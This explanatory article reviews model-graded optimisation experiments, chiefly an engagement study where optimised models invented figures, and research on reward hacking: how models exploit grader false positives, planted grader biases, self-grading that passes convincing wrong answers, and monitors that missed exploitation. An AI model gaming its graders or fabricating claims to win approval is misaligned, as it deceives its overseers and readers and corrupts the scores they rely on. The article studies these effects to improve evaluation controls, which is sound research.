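# Judge-Swap and Held-Out Grader Controls in Model-Graded Optimisation Experiments

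## What is a model-graded optimisation experiment, and why must its graders be checked?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes in response to instructions. In a model-graded optimisation experiment, researchers optimise one language model for a goal, such as winning likes, sales or votes, and use other language models to score its outputs. One scoring model stands in for the audience. Another counts how many outputs are harmful, meaning false, deceptive or likely to encourage something dangerous. Researchers use these scores to find out whether the pressure to please an audience makes a model's writing worse in ways nobody asked for.

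Companies already apply that pressure. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an ad-writing model trained on click data, which raised the click-through rate by 6.7% over an earlier model trained only to imitate existing ads. *PushGen* (2025), which studies phone notifications for videos, reports that clicks respond strongly to idols' names and specific numbers, and that training on clicks can amplify this until the text no longer matches the video. Simulated readers let researchers study the same pressure cheaply and without misleading anyone, but every figure in such an experiment, including the harm count, then depends on a language model's judgement.

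### One cycle of the experiment

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the best-known published case, covers sales, elections and social media. The cycle below follows the setup of its social-media part. In the invented news item used here, a warehouse fire in the town of Ellery injured 14 people on Tuesday. The fire is out, and investigators do not yet know the cause.

The author model, which is the model being optimised, receives the article and an instruction to write a post that will get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. It writes two posts, which go to the engagement grader, a model that simulates the audience. El and Zou run this grader as twenty simulated readers, each with a different character sketch. Each reader comments on the posts and picks one to "like", and the post with the most likes wins. The researchers then train the author model on the winning post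 and, in a second version of the method, also train it to predict the readers' comments. They do this for about a thousand articles. The engagement grader is also the training grader, because its picks determine which posts the author model is trained on.

After training, researchers measure the results on articles that were not used in training. The optimised author competes against its earlier version, and a win rate above 50% counts as an engagement gain. A harm grader, whose score is not optimised, reads each article beside its post and answers a yes-or-no question. For disinformation, El and Zou ask whether the post introduces numbers or other quantitative claims that are not in the article. The share of "yes" answers is the measured harm rate, and the change in that rate from the start to the end of optimisation is the harm trend.

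### Changing the weights, or revising in context

Training on the winning posts changes the author's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. The simplest version, rejection fine-tuning, trains the author only on the winners, which makes similar text more probable. Reinforcement learning turns the grader's verdict into a numerical reward and makes text with higher rewards more probable. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning on models that argued old London criminal cases before a simulated juror, with the juror's change of belief as the reward. When the juror began sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

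Optimisation can also work without changing the model's weights. The author model sees its earlier drafts and their scores, and revises over several rounds. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite tweets this way, with GPT-3.5 scoring engagement and a separate tool, Perspective API, scoring toxicity. Without safeguards, toxicity trended upwards in 55% to 85% of runs, depending on the author model. A patternless sequence would trend upwards about half the time, so 55% is a much weaker effect than 85%. What a model picks up in context is lost when the conversation ends, whereas a change to its weights affects everything it writes later.

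### Two grading roles

Errors in the engagement grader change the posts. If the grader gives too much credit to exclamation marks, the author will eventually use more of them, provided that it already uses them occasionally. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that optimisation can reinforce a pattern only when the model produces it and the grader rewards it. The kind of error a grader makes matters more than how often it errs. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall or wreck it.

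In an early case that involved no change of weights, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used GPT-3.5 to both edit and judge college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who rated the last drafts lower than earlier ones. Scores from a second copy of the judge, which was given each essay without the preceding conversation, stayed close to the human scores.

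The harm grader's errors don't change the posts, only what is reported about them. It therefore helps to use different models for the two roles. Wei and colleagues used one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both as the juror and as the auditor that counted fabrications. If that model tends to overlook a certain kind of invented evidence, such evidence may sway the juror, and the auditor may then miss it too.

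### Error rates, and two ways to state a change

A false positive, for a harm grader, is a harmless post that it labels harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless posts that receive this label. The false-negative rate is the share of all harmful posts that the grader passes as harmless. Write *h* for the true harm rate, *a* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the false-negative rate. Then, on average,

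measured harm rate = *h*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*a*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation for graded answers, and here it is rewritten for harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and the grader has a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 20%. It catches 8 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags about 30 of the 990 harmless ones. The measured rate is 3.8% when the true rate is 1%, and most of the flags are false alarms. This situation is normal in these experiments because harm is usually rare.

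As long as the grader does better than chance, constant error rates shrink a trend but do not create one. If true harm triples from 1% to 3% and the grader's error rates stay the same, the measured rate rises by 1.5 percentage points to 5.3%, while the true rate rises by 2 points. But if true harm stays at 1% and the false-positive rate rises from 3% to 6%, because the posts have changed in a way that confuses the grader, the measured rate rises to 6.7%, a false increase of about 3 points that is larger than the real increase in the first example.

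So it matters a great deal whether the grader errs equally often on the author's early and late posts, and we shouldn't assume it does. The author before and after optimisation is effectively two models, and a grader's accuracy can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders on an index from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the same case study, a correction that assumed equal error rates for both models gave a confident estimate of the difference between them, but with the wrong sign.

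Small changes in the grading set-up can shift results as much as the effects under study. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses using twelve prompts that differed in wording but shared one definition of harm. For one of the six models graded, the measured harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Copyright cases were by far the most sensitive to wording, while the widest gap for misinformation was 5.4 points. Keeping the wording fixed avoids this variation in a before-and-after comparison, but does not show which wording was right.

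The harm grader in El and Zou's social-media experiment flagged disinformation in 1.66% of one author's posts before optimisation and in 4.79% after one form of training. The absolute change is 3.1 percentage points, or an increase from roughly 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. The relative change, which is the difference divided by the starting value, is 188.6%. Almost any relative change looks large when the starting rate is low, so readers also need the absolute figures to judge how many posts are involved. False positives distort the relative change most because they inflate the starting value. In the example above, true harm rose by 200%, but the measured rate rose by about 40%.

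### Why a harm curve can rise

Suppose the measured harm rate in the Ellery experiment goes from 2% to 5%. The plainest reading is that the author became more harmful, and now writes posts like this one:

> 23 hurt in the Ellery warehouse fire, and the owners KNEW it was a death trap.

The article gives 14 injured and no word about the owners. Anyone who compares the two will object.

Or the author learned a style that the harm grader mislabels:

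> 3 things to know about the Ellery fire: 14 people hurt, the flames are out, and the cause is still a mystery.

Every fact here matches the article, but the number 3 does not appear in it, so a grader that checks literally for new numbers may well answer "yes". If simulated readers favour lists, optimisation will produce more lists, and the curve will rise even if no claim is false. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with the safety classifier LLaMA Guard, which flagged some harmless answers as unsafe after a method moved a model away from flat refusals and towards discussing the topic. Style can also hide harm, so a flat harm curve needs checking as much as a rising one. When *Know Thy Judge* (2025) recast model outputs as storytelling, the false-negative rates of three safety graders rose by 0.12 to 0.24, with virtually no effect on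 human judgments.

A different possibility is that the engagement gain exists only for one grader, and the harm is a by-product of pleasing it:

> Ellery fire in numbers: 14 hurt, 47 firefighters, 2,300 pallets gone, 6 hours of flames.

The last three figures are invented, so the harm grader is right to flag them. But suppose this engagement grader gives extra credit for dense figures that other audiences would scroll past. The author's higher score would then be a result of grader exploitation, because it came from the grader's errors and not from more engaging posts. The experiment would still have found real fabrication, but it would not have shown that competition for human attention causes it.

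Finally, the change may be sampling noise.

> About 20 people hurt in a warehouse fire in Ellery on Tuesday.

An author that nobody has optimised will get a figure wrong like this from time to time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two batches from the same model will contain different numbers of bad posts. If the true rate is 2%, about 95 in 100 batches of 1,000 posts will contain between 11 and 29 bad ones. This variation could easily explain a rise from 20 bad posts to 25, but is unlikely to explain a rise from 20 to 50. One of El and Zou's reported increases in unsafe encouragement is from 1.60% to 1.69%, a relative rise of 5.6% but only about one extra post per 1,000. Training is also partly random, and counting posts from a single run does not capture that variation.

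Nothing forces a choice between these readings. One curve can contain some real harm, some mislabelled lists and some luck.

### Four controls

Researchers have four main ways to separate these explanations. The first is to score the same posts again with held-out graders, which played no part in the optimisation. If a second harm grader also finds the rise, that is evidence against a quirk of the first; if a second engagement grader also rates the new posts as more engaging, that is evidence against a gain confined to the training grader. The second is a family check, which compares how graders treat text from their own model family (models from one developer that share architecture, data or training lineage) with how they treat other text. It can rule out that a shared family produced the engagement gain or distorted the harm trend. The third is a human audit, in which people label a sample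 of posts from before and after optimisation. It can rule out mislabelled style even where every model grader makes the same mistake. The fourth and most demanding is to repeat the optimisation from the beginning with another engagement grader. If harm rises again, it was not merely a by-product of optimising for the first grader.

"Judge swap" can mean either re-scoring the same posts with a different grader or re-running the experiment with one. Only re-running addresses sampling noise, because it produces new posts. Even if ten graders agree on one batch of posts, that batch may be unrepresentative. Re-running doesn't always take much compute. El and Zou say a single training run of their small author models takes one to two hours on one graphics processor, not counting generating and grading the posts.

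## What did the best-known simulated social-media experiment find, and who graded it?

El and Zou of Stanford University released *Moloch's Bargain* in October 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML listed it in its 2026 programme. The abstract gives figures for three markets. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. Two OpenAI models produced all of these numbers, one by playing the audience and the other by counting the harm.

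### Design

In all three markets, the author model writes from a source text and is instructed to stay faithful to it. In the sales task, it reads an Amazon electronics product description and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the elections task, it reads a real candidate's biography and writes a short campaign speech. In the social-media task, it reads a CNN or Daily Mail article and writes a post. For each task, El and Zou drew 1,024 items for training and a separate 1,024 for testing.

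The author models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. El and Zou trained them for one pass through the data using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the twenty simulated readers and guessed what each would "like" based on a character sketch. The sketches come from PRODIGy, a dataset of dialogue profiles. The two that El and Zou print describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter, washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

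The larger model, gpt-4o, measured harm by answering the yes-or-no questions, which El and Zou call probes. It took no part in choosing the training posts, so it was a held-out grader. Engagement had no held-out grader, because gpt-4o-mini both picked the posts that Qwen and Llama trained on and judged the contests that measured their improvement. The two graders come from the same developer, which did not make Qwen or Llama.

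### The two training methods

The author writes out some reasoning before each post, and the audience never sees it. Write *a* for the article, *m*₁ and *m*₂ for two outputs (each one a post with its reasoning), and *m*ᵧ for the output whose post won more likes. Rejection fine-tuning adjusts the author to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(RFT) = −E[log π(*m*ᵧ | *a*)]

Here π(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the author produces output *m* when given article *a*, and E is the average over articles. Lowering the quantity makes the winning outputs, including their reasoning, more probable.

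Text feedback, the method that El and Zou introduce, adds a term for predicting the readers' comments, where *t*ᵢ is the comment of reader *i*:

L(TFB) = L(RFT) − λ E[Σᵢ log π(*t*ᵢ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

The weight λ sets how much the comments count, and El and Zou set it to 1. They reason that a like applies to a whole post, whereas a comment can identify the part that worked. But the method also trains the author on twenty gpt-4o-mini comments per article. El and Zou acknowledge that the author might be picking up stylistic cues, and that a simulated audience may favour posts that match its own style.

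In an appendix, El and Zou made gpt-4o-mini the author as well as the audience. Text feedback then left its social-media win rate one point below 50%, or two points above with a second audience, described below. This weak result is consistent with the method mainly teaching other authors to write like gpt-4o-mini, which would probably help gpt-4o-mini itself very little. The evidence is thin, though, and El and Zou ask for more evaluation before drawing conclusions. They give no harm rates for this author, and they never ran the elections version because OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the job as unsafe.

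### What the 7.5% measures

El and Zou's social-media figure of 7.5% is the win rate minus 50. Qwen after text feedback won about 57.5% of its contests against untrained Qwen. This doesn't translate directly into likes, because a post on a real platform competes with thousands of others and most people scroll past without choosing anything.

It was also the largest of four social-media gains. The other three were 5.4 points for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, 2.8 for Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and 2.4 for Llama with text feedback.

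All the social-media figures in the abstract come from one trained model, Qwen after text feedback, but the sales and election figures each combine results from two trained models. In sales, the 6.3% gain belongs to Llama after rejection fine-tuning, whose measured misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported with that gain belongs to Llama after text feedback. In elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's, and both harm figures (22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric) are Qwen's. The trade-offs are broadly similar when gains and harms are taken from the same model, and Llama's election disinformation rose by 26.2%.

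### The harm results

The table gives gpt-4o's harm rates for the social-media posts, averaged over three gradings. The changes in brackets are relative to the untrained author, and the post counts are each rate multiplied by 1,024, the size of the test set.

| Author | Disinformation | Posts | Unsafe encouragement | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 1.66% | 17 | 1.60% | 16 |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 41 | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 17 |
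| Qwen, text feedback | 4.79% (+188.6%) | 49 | 1.86% (+16.3%) | 19 |
| Llama, untrained | 7.78% | 80 | 0.98% | 10 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 68 | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 13 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.53% (−28.9%) | 57 | 1.37% (+39.8%) | 14 |

Only the increase in Qwen's disinformation is hard to attribute to chance. It rose by 32 posts after text feedback. The standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance, is about 8 posts for two batches of this size with rates like Qwen's. The increases in unsafe encouragement were between one and four posts each, and Llama's 39.8% increase was four posts.

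Llama's disinformation fell under both training methods while its engagement rose, so in this experiment an author model could get more likes with fewer invented numbers. Llama's disinformation rate started at almost five times Qwen's, but after text feedback the two were within a point of each other. This audience may reward a certain density of figures and move any author model towards it, regardless of where the model started, but two author models are too few to tell.

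El and Zou summarise the four disinformation changes as an average increase of 71.1%. This is the mean of four percentage changes, and it is dominated by Qwen's, which is large because Qwen's starting rate was low. Averaging the rates themselves gives a much smaller change, from 4.7% for the untrained authors to 5.2% for the trained ones, a relative rise of about 11%.

The disinformation probe covers only quantitative claims, so a post that invents a motive or a culprit passes if its figures are right. El and Zou give the example of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, for which the article reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained author's post gave no death toll, so it couldn't get the number wrong. The post after rejection fine-tuning said at least 78, and the post after text feedback wrongly said 80. A higher rate of flagged posts could therefore mean that an author gets a larger share of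 its figures wrong, or that it uses more figures and gets the same share wrong, and the published rates don't distinguish between the two.

In sales and elections, all twelve measured changes were increases. Together they are stronger evidence than any one increase, but the twelve changes rest on only six baselines because the two training methods share them. The largest absolute increase was in populism, where Qwen went from 26.7% to 30.0%, or 34 more speeches, with a standard error of about 20. The populism probe checks for charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken", so it partly measures vocabulary.

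Qwen's sales result fits the paper's thesis badly. Measured misrepresentation rose by 57.1% after rejection fine-tuning, but the win rate stayed at 50.1%, so the harm rose without competitive success. The count rose only from about 9 pitches to 15, which makes noise a more likely explanation than a hidden mechanism. The probe's wording is also odd. It follows the US law on unfair and deceptive trade practices, and is used to check whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises such conduct. It would be plainer to check whether the pitch misdescribes the product.

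El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between competitive gains and harm in eight of ten combinations of author and probe. Each correlation uses at most three points (the untrained author and its two trained versions), so a strong one is easy to get.

### A second audience, played by the same model

The paper's most ambitious check is a second audience. El and Zou replaced the character sketches with short demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man who lives in a city and has little education and a low income. They drew the attributes at random, then repeated the whole optimisation with new audience choices, new training and new posts.

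El and Zou's "alternative audience model" appears to be the same language model, gpt-4o-mini, given a different description of each reader. The term could easily be taken to mean a different language model, but El and Zou write that gpt-4o-mini ran the simulated users in all their experiments, and their account of computing resources names no other model for the audience.

Engagement gains survived the change. On social media, the average gain from text feedback was 5.0 points with the character sketches and 5.8 with the demographic profiles. The harm results held up less well, as these average relative changes show:

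| Probe | Character sketches | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Elections: populism | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections: disinformation | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |

El and Zou conclude that their findings on populism and misrepresentation are robust, while those on disinformation and unsafe encouragement depend more on how one specifies the audience. They suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to nearly everyone, whereas the effect of the rhetoric behind the other two harms may depend on traits such as worldview, which a character sketch includes but a demographic profile doesn't.

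Part of the drop comes from a difference in baselines. Qwen's disinformation rate after text feedback was 4.79% with both audiences, but its untrained rate was 1.66% in one set of results and 2.70% in the other. Untrained Qwen had no contact with either audience, and its instructions don't mention one, so the two baselines should measure the same thing. They differ by about 11 posts, with a standard error of between 6 and 7, so chance could easily explain the difference. That difference alone explains why one reported rise is 188.6% and the other is 77.4%. Pooling the two untrained batches gives a baseline of about 2.2%, which means Qwen's disinformation rate slightly more than doubled. This is probably a better estimate than either published figure.

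The baseline doesn't explain the whole difference between the two audiences. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate was 3.97% with the first audience, which suggests a clear harm trend. With the second it was 2.38%, slightly below the untrained rate, which suggests no such trend. If changing the character descriptions can make this much difference while the model behind them stays the same, changing the model could plausibly make more.

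### Three gradings of the same posts

gpt-4o graded each batch of texts three times, and the published harm rates are averages of the three. Repetition shows how much the grader's answers vary when nothing else changes, and sometimes they varied a good deal. For Qwen's posts after rejection fine-tuning, the three disinformation rates were 4.98%, 3.23% and 3.71%, which means that gpt-4o flagged about 51 posts on one pass and 33 on another.

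Grading the same posts repeatedly can't reveal a grader's bias. If gpt-4o mistakes the 3 in "3 things to know" for an invented statistic, it may well do so on every pass, and the three rates will agree but all be too high. Repeated grading also misses the chance variation in which posts the author model happened to write. The gradings of the first batch from untrained Qwen ran from 1.56% to 1.76%, and those of the second from 2.44% to 2.93%. Either set alone would have made the baseline look much more certain than it was.

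El and Zou report the 188.6% rise with a standard deviation of 2.1%, which covers only the spread in the trained author's three rates and omits the spread in the baseline. With both included, grading noise alone comes to roughly 18 percentage points either way. El and Zou also divide each change by its reported deviation and average the results, which for social-media disinformation gives 22.56 standard deviations from no change. Nearly all of this comes from Qwen after text feedback, where the three gradings happened to fall within 0.2 points of each other. The average therefore measures how consistently gpt-4o repeated its answers and is little guide to how certain the harm trend is.

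El and Zou made one check for bias in the harm grader. They labelled 100 of the graded texts by hand, only twenty for each probe.

### People's preferences

El and Zou also tested engagement with real people. They recruited 40 participants online, showed them pairs of product descriptions in random order, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. One description in each pair came from untrained Llama and the other from Llama trained with text feedback. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, El and Zou had 925 answers from 38 people about 49 products. Participants chose the trained model's description 520 times (56.2%).

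The same model had won 55.9% in simulation, and El and Zou take the close match as strong evidence that the gains transfer from simulated customers to real ones. The direction of the result is good evidence that this model's gain was more than a quirk of gpt-4o-mini, but the closeness of the match deserves less weight. Even if all 925 answers were independent, the margin of error on the human figure would be about 3 points either way. They were not, because 19 people judged each pair, so a few especially good or bad descriptions could move the total noticeably.

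The test covered only sales and one author model, so it doesn't show whether real readers would prefer the social-media posts. Participants chose the more appealing of two descriptions but were not asked whether either was misleading. A fabricated material or feature might have helped a description win. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might weaken the harm trend if an author model were trained on real feedback.

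Simulated customers have also misled researchers about sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared a simulator with real customers at matching points in sales conversations. After the seller made a pitch, 45.3% of real customers kept deliberating, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. When the seller pushed to close the deal, real customers resisted 18.9% of the time and simulated customers 10.7%. An author optimised against that simulator would learn pressure tactics that lose real sales. El and Zou tested single paragraphs rather than conversations, so the finding doesn't overturn their human result, but it makes extending that result to other simulators and other kinds of selling risky.

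### What nobody has swapped yet

El and Zou varied the author model, the training method and the descriptions of the audience, but not the two grading models. gpt-4o-mini played every simulated reader, customer and voter, and gpt-4o answered every harm probe. They report no scores from any other grading model. Human participants were the only independent judges of the competitive gains, and they judged only one of the three tasks.

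No replication with a different grader seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest later work studies related behaviour in other settings. *MemeEconomy* (2026) compared ten models under normal and desperate economic conditions. All ten misbehaved more when desperate, by an average of 14.8 percentage points, and by 8 points for Qwen3-8B. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined messages between competing AI-run businesses and found that most of the misaligned content was false factual claims. Such messages were more likely when a business was low on stock, and became rarer as the simulation went on. One person validated the labels.

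Both results make it more believable that competitive pressure can produce dishonest text. But they concern how models respond to a situation, while El and Zou's claim is about what a model learns from an audience's choices. It is still unknown whether another harm grader would also find Qwen's 32 extra posts, or whether Qwen would have written them for an audience not played by gpt-4o-mini.

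## How does a model under optimisation come to exploit its grader?

Grader exploitation usually starts by accident. An author model that writes thousands of outputs will occasionally produce a bad one that the training grader credits anyway. Training then makes similar outputs slightly more probable, so the next batch contains more of them. The grader credits many of those too, and training raises their probability again. Over many rounds, a rare kind of output can become the model's usual one, even if the model never identifies the grader's error.

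A training grader's false positives are bad outputs that earn credit, such as wrong answers it accepts as correct. Every grader has some. Before paying for a training run, researchers would like to know which ones the model will learn to produce.

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues propose a short formula. The exposure of a pattern is

exposure = *N* × *p* × FPR

where *N* is the number of outputs the author writes in each training step, *p* is the share of them that show the pattern, and FPR is the grader's false-positive rate for that pattern. The product is the number of wrongly rewarded outputs to expect per step when training begins. A flaw that the author never stumbles on has an exposure of zero, however bad the flaw is.

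In their experiments, the author solves maths problems and the grader compares each answer with a reference answer. The exploits are replies with no mathematics in them. Here are two patterns from one run, with 256 outputs per step:

| Pattern | Share of the author's outputs | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority for an answer it doesn't give | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
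| Claims that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

Knowing only how often the grader accepts an exploit, or only how often the author produces it, is not enough to predict which exploit will spread first. In one run, the grader accepted the claim of proof nine times in ten, but the author produced the claim of authority 3.6 times as often and exploited it first, at step 60. In another run, the author imitated system messages more often than it claimed a proof, but the grader accepted the imitations only 30% of the time, and the claim of proof spread first.

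The main evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who did 36 runs of 300 steps each, with a small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) as the author and seven graders. They tracked 14 known patterns, measuring how often each grader accepted each pattern and how often the author produced it, and recorded the exposure scores before training. A rule-based checker that did not affect the rewards checked which answers were correct.

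Without intervention, the model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to the examples in a preliminary round of training. Each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these rates among the patterns between runs. The rotation makes the test causal, because the grader and its flaws stay the same while the models differ in how often they produce each pattern.

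The optimised model exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate spread first in 6 of those runs, and the most frequent pattern in only 2. Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to a grader's safety. Of two related graders, the model exploited the more accurate one (97.9%) in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one (93.3%) in one of three. The more accurate grader was much easier to fool with two of the patterns, which an average over ordinary answers doesn't reveal.

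Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of six further runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first one. Once the first pattern fills most of a batch, only a pattern that the grader accepts even more often can spread. Researchers who read only the final outputs may therefore find a different exploit from the one that emerged first.

These results are weak evidence of how common exploitation is. No exploitation occurred in the three runs without planted patterns. In the main runs, the planted text replaced about a quarter of the preliminary training examples, far more than a normal dataset would contain by accident.

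### Why hard prompts help exploits spread

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained author solved about one time in six. The 12 runs on easy problems produced none, although some patterns in those runs had exposures several times higher than the lowest exposure that led to exploitation on hard problems.

The explanation lies in how the training method, GRPO, weighs rewards. The author writes eight answers to each problem, and GRPO compares each answer with the other seven. If the grader accepts a share *q* of the eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of

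√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

An accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted out of eight, and about 0.5 if six are accepted. On a hard problem, an empty reply that the grader wrongly accepts may be the only accepted answer in its group, so training strongly reinforces it. On an easy problem, several correct answers are accepted too, and the empty reply may even become less likely, because training reinforces a pattern only if the grader accepts it more often than the model's average output. Lyu and colleagues estimate that each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems. Their hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

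### What the author learns along with the exploit

Learning an exploit can also change a model's other behaviour. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using an exact checker with planted errors. In one run, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain polite opening word. In another, it accepted any answer that contained the name of a certain programming language. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for a checker without planted errors.

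The two words had different effects because each tends to appear with a different kind of text. With the polite word, the author mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word at the start. With the language name, it began to write imitation code followed by a made-up result. Training reinforced the whole reply, including the part that ruined the answer. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and on whether replies that showed it were better or worse than average. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. When they halved the range of near-misses that the checker accepted, by allowing errors on only one side of the true answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but the author ended up worse.

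Something similar could happen with news posts. If simulated readers like posts that are full of figures, and the article contains only two, an author that learns to supply more will have to invent them or take them from outside the article.

The grader's false-positive rate can also rise during training. In Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model wrote answers to school maths problems and graded them without a reference answer. After training on its own verdicts it passed 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its false-positive rate on wrong answers had gone from 65% to 91%. The new wrong answers were shorter and tidily laid out, with errors in the arithmetic itself. Zhou's explanation is that a grader with no reference can judge only whether an answer looks right, so training on its verdicts selects for convincing mistakes. (Many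 of them also convinced graders from other model families.)

As a control, Zhou kept the data and training method the same but rewarded exact matches to the correct answer. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy hardly moved, so the inflation came from rewarding the grader's verdicts, not from this kind of training in general.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary experiment, nobody knows in advance whether the training grader has an exploitable flaw, or when the model will begin exploiting it. That makes it hard to tell whether a method for detecting exploitation works. Researchers can test the method with a positive control, a test case where they know the effect is present because they planted it. If the method misses the planted flaw, its failure to detect exploitation elsewhere is weak evidence that none occurred.

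Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test of reward hacking for graders that score open-ended writing against a rubric, a list of written criteria. One grader gives an ordinary rubric score. Another adds a bonus of 0.5 when it detects a single planted feature. Qwen3-4B, the model that produces the writing, trains on the sum, and the researchers can track each score separately.

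They planted four preferences, one at a time, in two tasks. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began:

| Planted preference | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings and warm closing phrases | not exploited | 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A rigid layout | 301 | not exploited |

Wang and colleagues counted exploitation as starting when the bonus made up a noticeable part of the total score and the planted feature had become common among top-scoring outputs. The exact thresholds are debatable, so they tried twelve combinations and used the most frequent starting point. The choice of thresholds made little difference for most runs, but for the layout bias the starting point ranged from step 301 to step 443.

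Within each task, the author found a bias sooner if the planted feature already tended to accompany good answers. This fits the idea of exposure, since a feature that accompanies good answers becomes more frequent before the bonus has had much effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited biases involved behaviour too rare for the author to discover in time. Both explanations are plausible, but six successful runs are too few to confirm them.

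Once discovered, an exploit seems to spread faster if the author model can produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the layout exploit spread much more slowly. Changing the size of the bonus barely changed how fast exploits spread.

Wang and colleagues tested ways to detect exploitation from training logs, using runs where they already knew whether it had occurred. A monitor that read a few outputs at each of 16 training steps, one step at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six exploited runs. In an experiment with unknown flaws, the lack of an alarm would have looked like evidence that those runs were sound. A more elaborate system that compared early outputs with late ones detected exploitation in all six.

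A positive control can also show whether an experiment runs long enough. Lyu and colleagues built one grader that accepted any answer outside the required format. The model under optimisation began to exploit it at step 150, so a 300-step run gives a model time to exploit an obvious flaw.

The same test could be used in an engagement experiment. Researchers could give their simulated readers a slight preference for posts that end with a question, repeat the training, and then score the results with a held-out engagement grader that lacks this preference. If the gain from the planted preference also appeared in the held-out scores, the held-out grader would not be working as a control. The planted feature has to be something the model writing the posts already does occasionally, and researchers must count it directly, because otherwise they can't tell a missed exploit from one that never developed.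 Passing the test wouldn't guarantee that the grader works against real biases, which are usually subtler and more entangled than planted ones. Wang and colleagues' ordinary rubric score also still comes from a language model with its own biases.

### Exploitation without a change of weights

Selection alone can produce an exploit. If a system writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a bad draft whenever the grader mistakenly scores it highest. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that at least one will exploit a rare grader mistake. If 1% of drafts contain such an exploit, a set of eight includes at least one about 8% of the time, and a set of 100 does so about 63% of the time.

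Rewriting a system's instructions can have the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser for a system that looks for defects and explains them. The optimiser added boilerplate full of terms the grader favoured to every explanation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that the share of explanations the grader passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Boilerplate in a prompt is much easier to notice than a similar trick in a model's weights, but it affects every later output until someone notices it.

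In a 2024 college-essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was both author and grader. Starting from 23 essays by real applicants, the author revised in response to the grader's comments and scores within one conversation, with no lasting prompt and no choice between drafts. Human raters with a background in the humanities used the same rubric, three to an essay, and none saw two drafts of the same essay. Their scores kept improving along with the grader's on only one criterion, grammar and punctuation.

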